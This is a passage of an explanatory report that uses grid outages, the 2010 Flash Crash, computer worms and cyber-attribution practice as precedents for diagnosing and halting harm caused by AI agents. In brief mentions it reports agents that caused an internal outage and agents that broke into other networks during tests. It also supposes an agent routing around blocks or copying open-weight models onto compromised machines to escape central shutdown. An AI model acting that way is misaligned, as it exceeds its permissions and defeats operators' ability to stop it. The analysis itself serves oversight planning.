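| North America, 2003 | Up to two days in parts of the US, longer in Ontario | About eight weeks, when engineers found the alarm bug | Nearly eight months |
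| Illinois, 2011 | No effect on customers | 15 days after the repairman read the logs | 22 days, from the contractor's reading of the logs |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | The worker reversed the change at once | None; the FBI's doubts became public after 26 months | None |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | One day provisionally, seven weeks for the government's report | Nearly 11 months |
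| Cloudflare, 2025 | About three hours for most traffic | Just over two hours | The same day |

Investigators often ruled out an attack much sooner than they explained the fault. This is encouraging for decisions about an emergency halt, which don't require knowing the exact fault. But even the quick answers came too late to prevent the first harm, and in Spain and Portugal 90 seconds was too short for any investigation.

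Cloudflare's engineers had big advantages because they owned the failing system, knew what they had recently changed, and could test their explanation by restoring the old file. By contrast, GE had to recreate a rare failure in a laboratory, and the Iberian panel brought together 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and other bodies. An outage involving an AI company, its customer and a victim would probably be closer to the Iberian case, since each would hold part of the evidence.

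The grid operators also restored power long before anyone had a full explanation.

### Why an attack seemed likely

In three of the cases, people suspected a threat that was already in the news: Blaster in 2003, something like Stuxnet in 2011 and Aisuru in 2025. In late 2026 AI agents are the obvious candidate, so people will probably suspect them in some outages they did not cause.

Coincidences are also easy to find in a large system. The Russian login was five months old when the repairman noticed it, and anyone who searches months of logs for something odd will probably find it. The failures in Ohio and at Cloudflare were more misleading, because faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms. When an overloaded server passes its work to a backup, the backup may fail for the same reason, which looks a lot like an infection from outside.

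Faults can also damage the evidence. FirstEnergy's operators lost the alarms that would have shown them what was happening, and GE later sent its customers a tool for repairing alarm logs that the bug had corrupted. At Cloudflare, the systems that collect debugging information used so much processing power that they slowed the network further.

Public statements made some of the mistakes harder to correct. Oldsmar's sheriff gave a definite answer after three days. According to the Associated Press, the Illinois fusion center meant its report as raw information, but the consultant who publicised it complained to Zetter that the center hadn't labelled it preliminary. The center might have prevented much of the panic by stating how confident it was.

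### How often a suspected attack is real

People remember these cases because the suspicion was wrong or doubtful, so they can't show how often such suspicions are wrong. When an early suspicion proves correct, people remember the event simply as an attack, like the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Attacks on water systems also happen. *Krishnamoorthi Blasts Trump Cybersecurity Cuts* (2026), a statement from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, refers to reports of cyberattacks on such systems in at least 12 states that summer. People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming an ordinary fault, and might have done so with OpenAI's internal outage of July 2026, which agents had caused.

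Measuring how often early suspicions of an attack are wrong would require a list of every large outage in which responders suspected one during the first hours, with the final cause of each. The list would be hard to compile. Cloudflare published its engineers' early guesses, but outages at companies that kept theirs private would be missing.

In the European telecoms figures for 2024, 8% of large outages were malicious. The share should be higher among outages where experienced engineers suspect an attack, provided their suspicions are better than chance, but the figures don't show how much higher.

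They also give no estimate for AI, because every incident is counted under one of four causes and AI is not among them. An outage caused by an AI agent that nobody had told to do harm would probably be recorded as a system failure or a human error.

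## The 2010 Flash Crash and other market disruptions

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained the fall, and no single machine had failed as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. Programs from many firms had traded with one another, each doing roughly what its owner had built it to do. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and economists still disputed it years later.

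### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. The exchange keeps an order book, which is a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. When there are few offers to buy, even a modest sale can push the price down a long way.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), quote the regulators' account of the day at length. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, adds figures from the investigation, on which he worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. In New York time, the main events were:

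- 2:32: The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned.
- 2:40: Offers to buy E-minis had dwindled to about 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning.
- 2:41 to 2:45: The E-mini lost about 5%, and offers to buy fell to about 1,000 contracts.
- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price began to recover soon after trading resumed.
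- 2:45 to 3:00: Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed and then rebounded.
- 3:08: The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price.

Waddell & Reed's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

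Some shares traded at absurd prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Traders had left placeholder bids of a cent in the order books without expecting anyone to sell to them. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

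### Why the official answer took almost five months

On the day of the crash, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, promised a review but named no cause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). Five days later, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton told regulators that it was "simply not acceptable" to answer that they didn't know (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, 2010).

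The two agencies' staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on 18 May. According to Berman, it contained facts but no real explanations. The CFTC already knew about the sale of 75,000 contracts, but it also knew that half of them were sold after 2:45, while the price was rising, so blaming the sale would have been premature.

The CFTC collected the E-mini data in a few weeks because all E-mini trading happened in one place. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team took until mid-August to combine their records. Data suppliers warned the team that nobody could reconstruct trading down to the millisecond, so the team mostly worked minute by minute. That was precise enough to show that buyers had disappeared from the E-mini first and from the share markets afterwards.

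Other SEC staff spent the summer interviewing traders, who said they had pulled out of the market because prices were moving so fast that they couldn't tell a real fall from a fault in their data. Many stopped without finding out which it was, because they couldn't trade on faulty data and didn't much want to trade if the fall was real. The staff had expected to hear about the New York Stock Exchange's own trading halts and about exchanges that had stopped sending orders to one another, but traders said that neither had mattered much.

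Berman said he could have given his speech months earlier if regulators had had a single record of every order and trade. In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring such a record, but brokers began reporting to it only in 2020.

### The argument over one large sale

The final staff report, dated 30 September 2010, attributed the crash to one large automated sale in a nervous market with few buyers. CME Group (2010) objected the next day that the seller had made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and had traded more than half of its contracts as prices rose. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that the sale simply pushed the price down. Several market participants also rejected the official explanation, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

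Two weeks later Berman replied that the critics had missed the point. He said the sale affected the market indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread. If so, the seller's share of trading at the bottom is weak evidence of how much it contributed to the fall.

The staff report also compared the sale with a similar programme that the same company had run on one day in the twelve months before the crash. The company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that day, but about twenty minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the speed of the sale mattered more than its size, although one comparison with a different day can't prove it.

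In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton interpreted the report as showing that there was "no one culprit".

### What trading records showed

Kirilenko and colleagues worked for the CFTC and had data that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, which the public can't see. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Some accounts bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The researchers classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared how both groups traded during the crash with how they had traded over the previous three days.

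The relationship between holdings and price movements stayed the same for high-frequency traders during the crash but changed for market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. An investigator looking for a malfunctioning program would have passed over them, even though their ordinary behaviour may have made the fall worse. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the relationship between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

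Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used data from Waddell & Reed and looked at the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that follows the same index and trades on stock exchanges, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, which left the seller dependent on the few buyers in Chicago. Steep falls had started more than two minutes earlier, so the breakdown better explains how far the E-mini fell than why it began to fall. It may explain more about individual shares, because the first shares to show a breakdown were also the first to crash, according to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

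Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, asked why buyers had left. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and the paper calls orders from such people "toxic". Its measure of toxicity, VPIN, divides trading into *n* blocks of equal volume *V* and finds how one-sided they are on average:

VPIN = (|*B*₁ − *S*₁| + … + |*B*ₙ − *S*ₙ|) / (*n* × *V*)

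Here *B* and *S* are the estimated volumes that buyers and sellers initiated in each block. A VPIN near 1 means that almost all the trading within each block pushed prices in one direction. Easley and colleagues found that VPIN had risen in the hours and days before the crash, which would have given market makers a reason to withdraw.

Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley and colleagues (2014) replied that this analysis tested a method they did not advocate. Because the timing of the peak is disputed, VPIN is weak evidence about the cause of the crash.

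### A suspect five years later

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The CFTC (2015) unsealed a civil case the same day. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represented a whistleblower, says its client's information prompted both cases and that the CFTC considered Sarao a significant factor in the crash. The official 2010 report had not named him.

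Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's could move prices that much. They chose 34 days of the E-mini's full order book, including the day of the crash. They compared the imbalance between buy and sell orders in each five-second interval with the price change over the next five seconds.

According to prosecutors, Sarao typically added orders to sell a total of 2,400 contracts slightly above the current price. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that this would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), whereas the price fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, which could mean that Sarao was active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

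An average taken mostly from ordinary days might not apply to a market that had lost 99% of its offers to buy. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an indirect effect if other firms' programs were checking for imbalances deep in the order book. They also argue that, even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Neither charge required prosecutors to prove that he caused the crash.

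### Different questions, different causes

Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. One event can have several. If the crash needed both a shortage of buyers and a fast sale, then removing either would have prevented it, and someone who blames the sale is no more wrong than someone who blames the shortage. The answers to the main counterfactual questions differ:

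- Without any large sale, a crash was less likely but still possible. Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two high-frequency programs and one participant who stood for everybody else. When everybody else accounted for half of the activity, 53 of 100 runs crashed, and extra selling like Waddell & Reed's raised this to 68. When everybody else accounted for 80%, the figures were 0 and 2.
- If Waddell & Reed had spread its sale over five hours again, other buyers would have had time to arrive, and there might have been no crash.
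- If the market makers had stayed, Easley and colleagues think that the crash might not have happened.
- If arbitrage had continued, the seller could have reached buyers in other markets, and the fall would probably have been shallower.
- If Sarao had stayed at home, prices would probably have crashed anyway.

The simulation's designers programmed both traders to chase price movements, so the results depend partly on that choice. The choice has some basis in real trading, since Kirilenko and colleagues found that from second to second, high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. But the simulation can't show how likely a crash is in the real market.

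Most of the studies are therefore compatible. The clearest conflict is over Sarao. The government treated his orders as a significant cause, while Aldrich and colleagues found that they had almost no effect. Their evidence is stronger than what the charges alone provide, but nobody can recreate the market conditions it came from.

### Disruptions with a quick explanation

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. The missed server still had that function, and it sent out millions of unwanted orders.

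Knight said on the same day that it had a technology problem, but finding the fault was harder. While the orders were still going out, its staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way. The wrong diagnosis made the damage worse, and switching off the whole system would have been safer.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points and recovered within minutes. Many traders thought that programs which read the news had sold automatically. The news agency and the White House quickly said that the report was false, so the public knew within minutes why prices had fallen. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and American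 prosecutors announced charges against alleged members almost three years later, in 2016.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but accidentally created one worth $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, found that its controls had blocked $255 billion of the basket. The rest went to a program that split it into smaller orders and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled. Share prices fell sharply across Europe, most of all in the Nordic countries. Citigroup identified the mistake within minutes and admitted it publicly within a day.

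Knight and Citigroup could explain their disruptions quickly because the whole mistake lay in their own systems, and stopping their orders stopped the damage. For the hoax, people only had to check whether one statement was true. No firm's records fully explained the Flash Crash. Waddell & Reed knew what it had sold but could not see why so many other traders were selling or leaving the market.

The US government bond market had a similar problem on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 16 basis points and rebounded, with no obvious news to explain it. Nine months later, staff from five government bodies, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, published a joint report based on detailed trading data. They found no single cause, but pointed to several things that had happened together, including heavy trading and a fall in the number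 of offers in the order book.

### Stopping the fall without knowing why

The pause in the E-mini did not depend on whether any of these explanations was correct. Many traders leave stop orders, standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. CME Group testified after the crash that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, as stop orders triggered the sale of about 400 contracts.

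The exchange's software was set to pause trading when stop orders were about to move the price by more than six points. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that during the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new opening price, as at the start of a normal day. This price was slightly higher than the last one before the pause, and the E-mini gained more than 40 points in the following three minutes.

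The exchange credits the pause with helping the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because they found that the wider market kept falling for about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, and turned upwards only when a stream of out-of-date SPY prices from outside the exchanges also stopped for a while. Those old prices had been mixed with current ones for more than three minutes, and the confusion may have driven traders away. But most of the traders Berman's colleagues interviewed used direct feeds from the exchanges, so the old prices should have mattered less to them. The pause probably helped the E-mini, though the evidence is the timing of a single event.

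The pause in futures trading did not protect individual shares. In testimony on 11 May 2010, CME Group said that the share markets had no similar safeguard and had continued to fall steeply. Many trading firms also paused their own trading, but at different times and under different conditions. Each firm's pause was a sensible way to protect itself, but together the pauses removed buyers that the market needed. Anyone who uses market circuit breakers as a model for halting AI would have to allow for the combined effect of such uncoordinated pauses.

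The SEC soon approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock on every exchange if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. By October 2010 the rule had paused trading in about a dozen stocks. Berman already preferred a system of price limits, which would block trades at extreme prices but let a stock recover by itself if it could.

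## Worms that spread further than their authors meant

A person writes and releases a worm, but its copies then usually spread from computer to computer without anyone directing them. Worms are therefore the closest older precedent for an AI agent that keeps acting after its operator has lost control. Unlike the Flash Crash, a worm usually has a single culprit, but finding that person may not settle whether they intended the damage.

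### How a worm copies itself

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) distinguishes worms from viruses. A virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program runs, whereas a worm doesn't need a host program. A worm looks for the addresses of other computers, gets into one through a software flaw or a guessed password, and starts a copy there. Both copies then look for more computers. If each copy infects more than one computer on average before someone removes it, the number of copies grows exponentially until the worm runs out of vulnerable computers or clogs the network.

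A worm's author may be unable to stop it after release because they don't know where the copies are and can't send them commands. The author could build in a stop command, but defenders who found it could use it too, and it might help them trace the author. Spafford found no mechanism in the Morris worm, the best-documented early case, for halting its spread.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise where it came from. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that security was poor, and he designed the worm to spread widely while using little computing time.

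For that to work, each computer should have had only one copy. A new copy therefore checked whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two was supposed to quit. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely report an infection, so he made one copy in seven keep running regardless. He expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear out the extra copies.

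He badly underestimated how often the worm would try to infect the same computer. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 copies that never quit. Infected computers slowed down, and some crashed.

The check was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) explain in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that copies arriving within seconds of one another could fail to complete it and then keep running. A busy computer could also take too long to complete the check, so overloading made further overloading more likely. Even a copy that was due to quit spent time guessing passwords first. Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was the main cause of the overload, but the worm would probably have caused some trouble without it.

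Some people first mistook the worm for an ordinary fault. Spafford, at Purdue University, thought a recurring hardware problem had come back and asked for a restart. Staff at MIT's Media Lab assumed a local program had run out of control, so they stopped it and went out for dinner. Cloudflare's engineers made the opposite mistake in 2025, when they took an ordinary fault for an attack.

### A guess that became a statistic

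People still often say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. The day after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that about 10% of MIT's 2,000 computers had the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who were on the MIT team, call this "a pure guess". Reporters got the 6,000 figure by applying the same percentage to the whole Internet.

According to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1989), nobody made an official count of infected computers, partly because no organisation was responsible for one. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 were infected, at a cost of $100,000 to $10 million. The lower count is more credible because it rests on reports from more than one site, but it is still rough.

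### Too late to call it back

When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Sudduth anonymously posted three steps for stopping it. The warning took more than a day to reach most of its readers. One relay computer held the warning for 20 hours, probably because the computer was out of service for most of the crisis.

Other programmers were faster, and before 6 a.m. a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had published a partial repair and a way to block the worm. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites had removed it. Many sites had disconnected from the network or turned off email to protect themselves. Disconnecting kept the worm out but also blocked the instructions for repairing the flaws. Turning off email did not stop the worm, which had other ways in. An emergency halt of AI systems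 could create a similar problem if it cut off the people working on a remedy.

### How Morris was found, and what he meant

The *New York Times* named Morris on 5 November, less than three days after he released the worm. The evening before, its reporter had told Spafford that at least two independent sources had confirmed the name.

The technical evidence was much less helpful. Logs that might have shown where one early infection came from had disappeared, and investigators disagreed about whether the worm had started at Cornell or MIT. The worm also tried and failed to send data to a Berkeley computer whose address it contained. Spafford suggests this may have been a trick to cast suspicion on people there. On the Friday, a reporter cited Pentagon sources who said the culprit was a student at MIT or Boston University.

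Federal officials told Spafford that they had statements from people Morris had talked to, records of early versions running at Cornell, and copies of the code from his account. Such evidence exists only if the person responsible knows what they have done, or has at least left drafts somewhere. An operator whose AI agent does something unexpected might not have told anyone or written an incriminating file.

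A jury convicted Morris, and the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage as well as to enter the computers. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss. An earlier version had repeated the mental requirement before the words about damage, but Congress removed the second mention in 1986. The Second Circuit concluded that only the access had to be intentional.

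The conviction therefore doesn't show that Morris wanted any computer to crash, and the court's account suggests that he didn't. Congress has since rewritten the provision to punish intended damage more heavily than reckless or accidental damage. The 1991 ruling did require intentional access, so it would not easily cover the AI companies whose agents broke into other networks during tests.

Spafford, writing before Morris had explained himself, thought nobody could work out the motive from the program. It contained no instructions to destroy data, but Morris could have left them out by accident or released the worm before adding them. Code that does contain such instructions can be better evidence of motive. *Analyzing the Attacker*, an article about the Witty worm of 2004, infers malice from that worm's destructive payload, its timing and its author's technical skill. An overload is much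 weaker evidence of malice, because a mistake can cause one.

### Slammer

SQL Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, one infected computer would become

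2^(*t*/8.5)

infected computers after *t* seconds, and would pass 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. The real worm slowed down as its own traffic clogged the network, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000.

Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and flights and took down the emergency telephone system in part of the United States. Network operators soon recognised the traffic and began to block the channel it used, many within an hour. This relieved the congestion but came far too late to prevent the infections. Blocking caused unusually little disruption because few important services used that channel. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

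The public still doesn't know who released the SQL Slammer worm. David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw it used, had shown a conference how to exploit that flaw, and he recognised his own demonstration code in the worm. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, he also describes two programming styles in the code, which might mean it had more than one author, though he calls this just a theory. An investigator who traced the code to Litchfield would have learned where the method came from, but not who released the worm.

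It is also unknown whether that person wanted the disruption. Mistakes in the code that chose its targets kept the worm from working entirely as designed. Its extreme speed may have been intended, or may have resulted from a very simple program with no built-in speed limit.

Litchfield wrote in 2010 that Slammer was still circulating, years after the emergency. APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) describes a search on about 300 widely distributed systems that found no trace of the worm, although some networks still had old blocks against it in place.

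### Weapons that travelled

The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in June 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but it also reached about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Its developers had tried to limit the harm by making the destructive part run only where it found particular industrial equipment and by setting the worm to stop spreading in June 2012.

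The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that a programming error had let it escape from the Natanz plant. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility, and the account of the escape is doubtful. Copies of the worm recorded the computers they had passed through, and researchers traced them back to five Iranian companies, some of them industrial contractors. The worm may therefore have begun to spread more widely from outside Natanz, as a side effect of getting it into the plant. Either way, an infected office computer in another country was not evidence that anyone had chosen to attack that office.

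The people who wrote NotPetya took much less care. On 27 June 2017 the worm spread through an update to accounting software used in Ukraine, and then through the internal networks of companies that did business there, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months later.

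The American statement described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine and called it reckless and indiscriminate. Even if that is right about who released NotPetya and where they wanted to do harm, it doesn't establish that they wanted to stop Maersk's ships. Rosneft, a Russian state-controlled oil company, reported an attack on the same day, so the attackers probably didn't choose every victim and may not have cared how far the worm spread.

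### How a domain name checked WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files for ransom and affected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to WSKG, an American public broadcaster.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher known as MalwareTech, found an unregistered domain name in WannaCry's code and registered it. He routinely did this to track malicious software, and had registered several thousand such names in the previous year. Each new copy of WannaCry first tried to contact the domain, and shut down if it got an answer. Registering the name therefore stopped new copies that could reach it, though it did not unlock files already encrypted.

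"We didn't know that we'd stopped it," Hutchins told TechCentral, which reports that about 200,000 systems contacted the domain within an hour. He later concluded that the check was probably not a deliberate off-switch. Researchers often run suspicious programs in an isolated environment that answers every request, so an answer from a domain that shouldn't exist would indicate that somebody was studying the program (reported in Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack*).

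Governments took much longer to assign blame officially. According to The Hill's *WH*, the press reported in June that the US National Security Agency considered North Korea responsible. British officials blamed North Korea in October, and the White House did so on 18 December, about seven months after the attack. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said of attribution that "we can't do it wrong and we can't rush it" (quoted by eWeek).

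### Stopping a worm before naming its author

WannaCry is the best example of a harm that people stopped long before they knew who was behind it. It is a weaker example of understanding the mechanism first, because Hutchins registered the domain before he knew what it did. Three days later, researchers found a version of WannaCry that checked a different domain, and this time they knew what registering it would do when they registered it, as Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes. The new version also shows that if a worm is stopped but nobody is caught, the same people or an imitator can release another.

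Berkeley's programmers worked out how to block the Morris worm before the newspapers named Morris. But understanding how a worm works helps only if there is still harm to prevent and a practical way to interrupt it. Operators recognised Slammer's traffic almost at once, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocking began long after the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable computers.

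In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of software packages, by stealing developers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages without needing to establish who had started the worm. Infected packages usually carried the name of another victim. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks thought, with moderate confidence, that an AI model had helped to write part of the code. Even if they were right, that help isn't evidence that an AI decided to release the worm.

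### The author may not have meant the damage

WannaCry shows even more clearly than Slammer that people who write code used in a worm may not intend the harm it does. WannaCry appears to have used code that the US National Security Agency had developed and that someone had leaked the month before, as Domain Incite notes. The agency's programmers did not choose to lock hospital computers. The United States said it had intelligence that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, had ordered the release, but someone who orders a worm's release does not necessarily intend to hit every computer it reaches.

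Knowing whether the author wanted the damage can help an investigator predict what will happen next. Someone who wanted it may try again after defenders stop the worm, while someone who released the worm by mistake may help them, as Morris tried to. There is still a good argument for holding a reckless author responsible, because a person who releases a program that spreads by itself should expect it to reach strangers. Spafford warned in the Morris case that excusing such behaviour would encourage more of it.

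### Where an AI agent differs from a worm

All copies of a worm normally follow the same fixed code. An MIT team finished converting the Morris worm back into readable code about 36 hours after its release, and from then on defenders could work out what it would try on any computer. Reading the software that runs an AI agent would show which tools the agent has, but not which ones it will use next. If defenders block one route, the agent may look for another, so a measure like Hutchins's domain registration might stop only what the agent is doing at the time.

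The difference also affects what an author could have foreseen. Morris did not expect his worm to overload computers, but he had written every step it took and could have found the mistake by testing it on an isolated network. Testing an AI agent gives its operator less assurance, because the agent may do something in an unfamiliar situation that it never did in the tests.

Some agents are easier to stop than a worm because they use a commercial model, and its provider can cut them off. If an agent installed an open-weight model on each computer it broke into, defenders would have no central way to shut it down and no fixed set of actions to block.

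## How cyber attribution works and why it is slow

Security companies began analyzing the NotPetya worm within hours of its release, but Britain and the United States did not blame the Russian military until months later. Analysts could work out how the worm spread by examining a copy of it. Governments needed evidence from outside the program to identify who was behind it, and they also had to decide whether to publish what they knew.

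In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three layers. On the tactical layer, analysts work out how the intrusion happened. On the operational layer, they combine the technical evidence with other information and develop competing explanations of what kind of attacker ran the operation. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical layer to the strategic one, because files on a disk can show how an intruder got in but rarely why. The order can also vary, since a tip from an intelligence source may start an investigation before anyone has noticed a technical problem.

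### From the first alert to a suspect

An investigation usually begins with an indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an intrusion. It may be an internet address from an earlier attack, a suspicious series of actions, or a hash, which is a short code that is computed from a file and stays the same unless the file changes. Automated scans find some indicators, and people who notice a computer behaving oddly report others.

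The responders then copy the memory, disks and logs of the affected machines. This often conflicts with the victim's wish to get back to work, because restarting a computer clears its memory and reinstalling software can overwrite the rest. Some intruders also change the times in log files to confuse investigators.

Investigators next reconstruct what the intruder did. They rarely catch attackers in the act, according to the policy institute ORF America, and often have to work from what is left behind. They may also see only part of an operation. In 2011 an employee of the security company RSA retrieved an email from a junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which let intruders into the network. The intruders compromised a login system that RSA sold to other organisations, and someone reportedly used this to break into the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. An investigator who looked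 only at Lockheed Martin would have missed the earlier break-in at RSA.

Analysts also compare the intrusion with earlier ones. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important modules and the code was not widely available. Code that many intruders use is much less informative. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how analysts link attackers, servers and techniques in graphs, so that a hypothesis about one incident carries over to others. A mistake about one incident can presumably lead to mistakes about the others.

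Investigators may be able to trace the attacker's servers to a person. A company that rented a server to the attacker may have registration details and logs, and a server the attacker owns may reveal a location. Attackers often use servers in several countries, and a formal legal request for a foreign company's records can take months.

Many of the best clues come from human habits. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's systems checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and not at lunchtime or on weekends. The code of a spying program called Careto contained Spanish slang. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had once used in a post containing his real name and email address.

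Such clues can connect a machine to an organisation. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album showed military hats and a building that the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but report that some leading security companies are more sceptical of tracing individuals.

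The target can suggest a motive. Someone who steals credit-card numbers is probably a criminal, and someone who searches for military strategy probably works for an intelligence agency. Damage is harder to interpret. A minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

Secret intelligence may settle questions that evidence from the victim's machines can't. In 1998 American investigators discovered a series of intrusions, which they named Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. Military analysts supplemented the technical evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for signs that anyone had recently installed communications equipment. From all this they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

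A government that already has intelligence on an attacker can identify it quickly. The FBI blamed North Korea less than four weeks after the hack of Sony Pictures came to light in November 2014. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) credits this result to malware, domain names and internet addresses that matched earlier North Korean campaigns. The *New York Times* later reported that the US National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks before the attack.

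### The 2018 guide

In 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* describes it as a collection of best practices with a simple scheme for describing attributions when information is incomplete or contradictory. The guide names five indicators:

- *Tradecraft* is the attacker's habitual behaviour.
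- *Infrastructure* is the servers, addresses and other channels the attacker works through.
- *Malware* is the malicious software itself.
- *Intent* is the attacker's commitment to certain actions, judged from the context.
- *External sources* are reports by companies, journalists and researchers.
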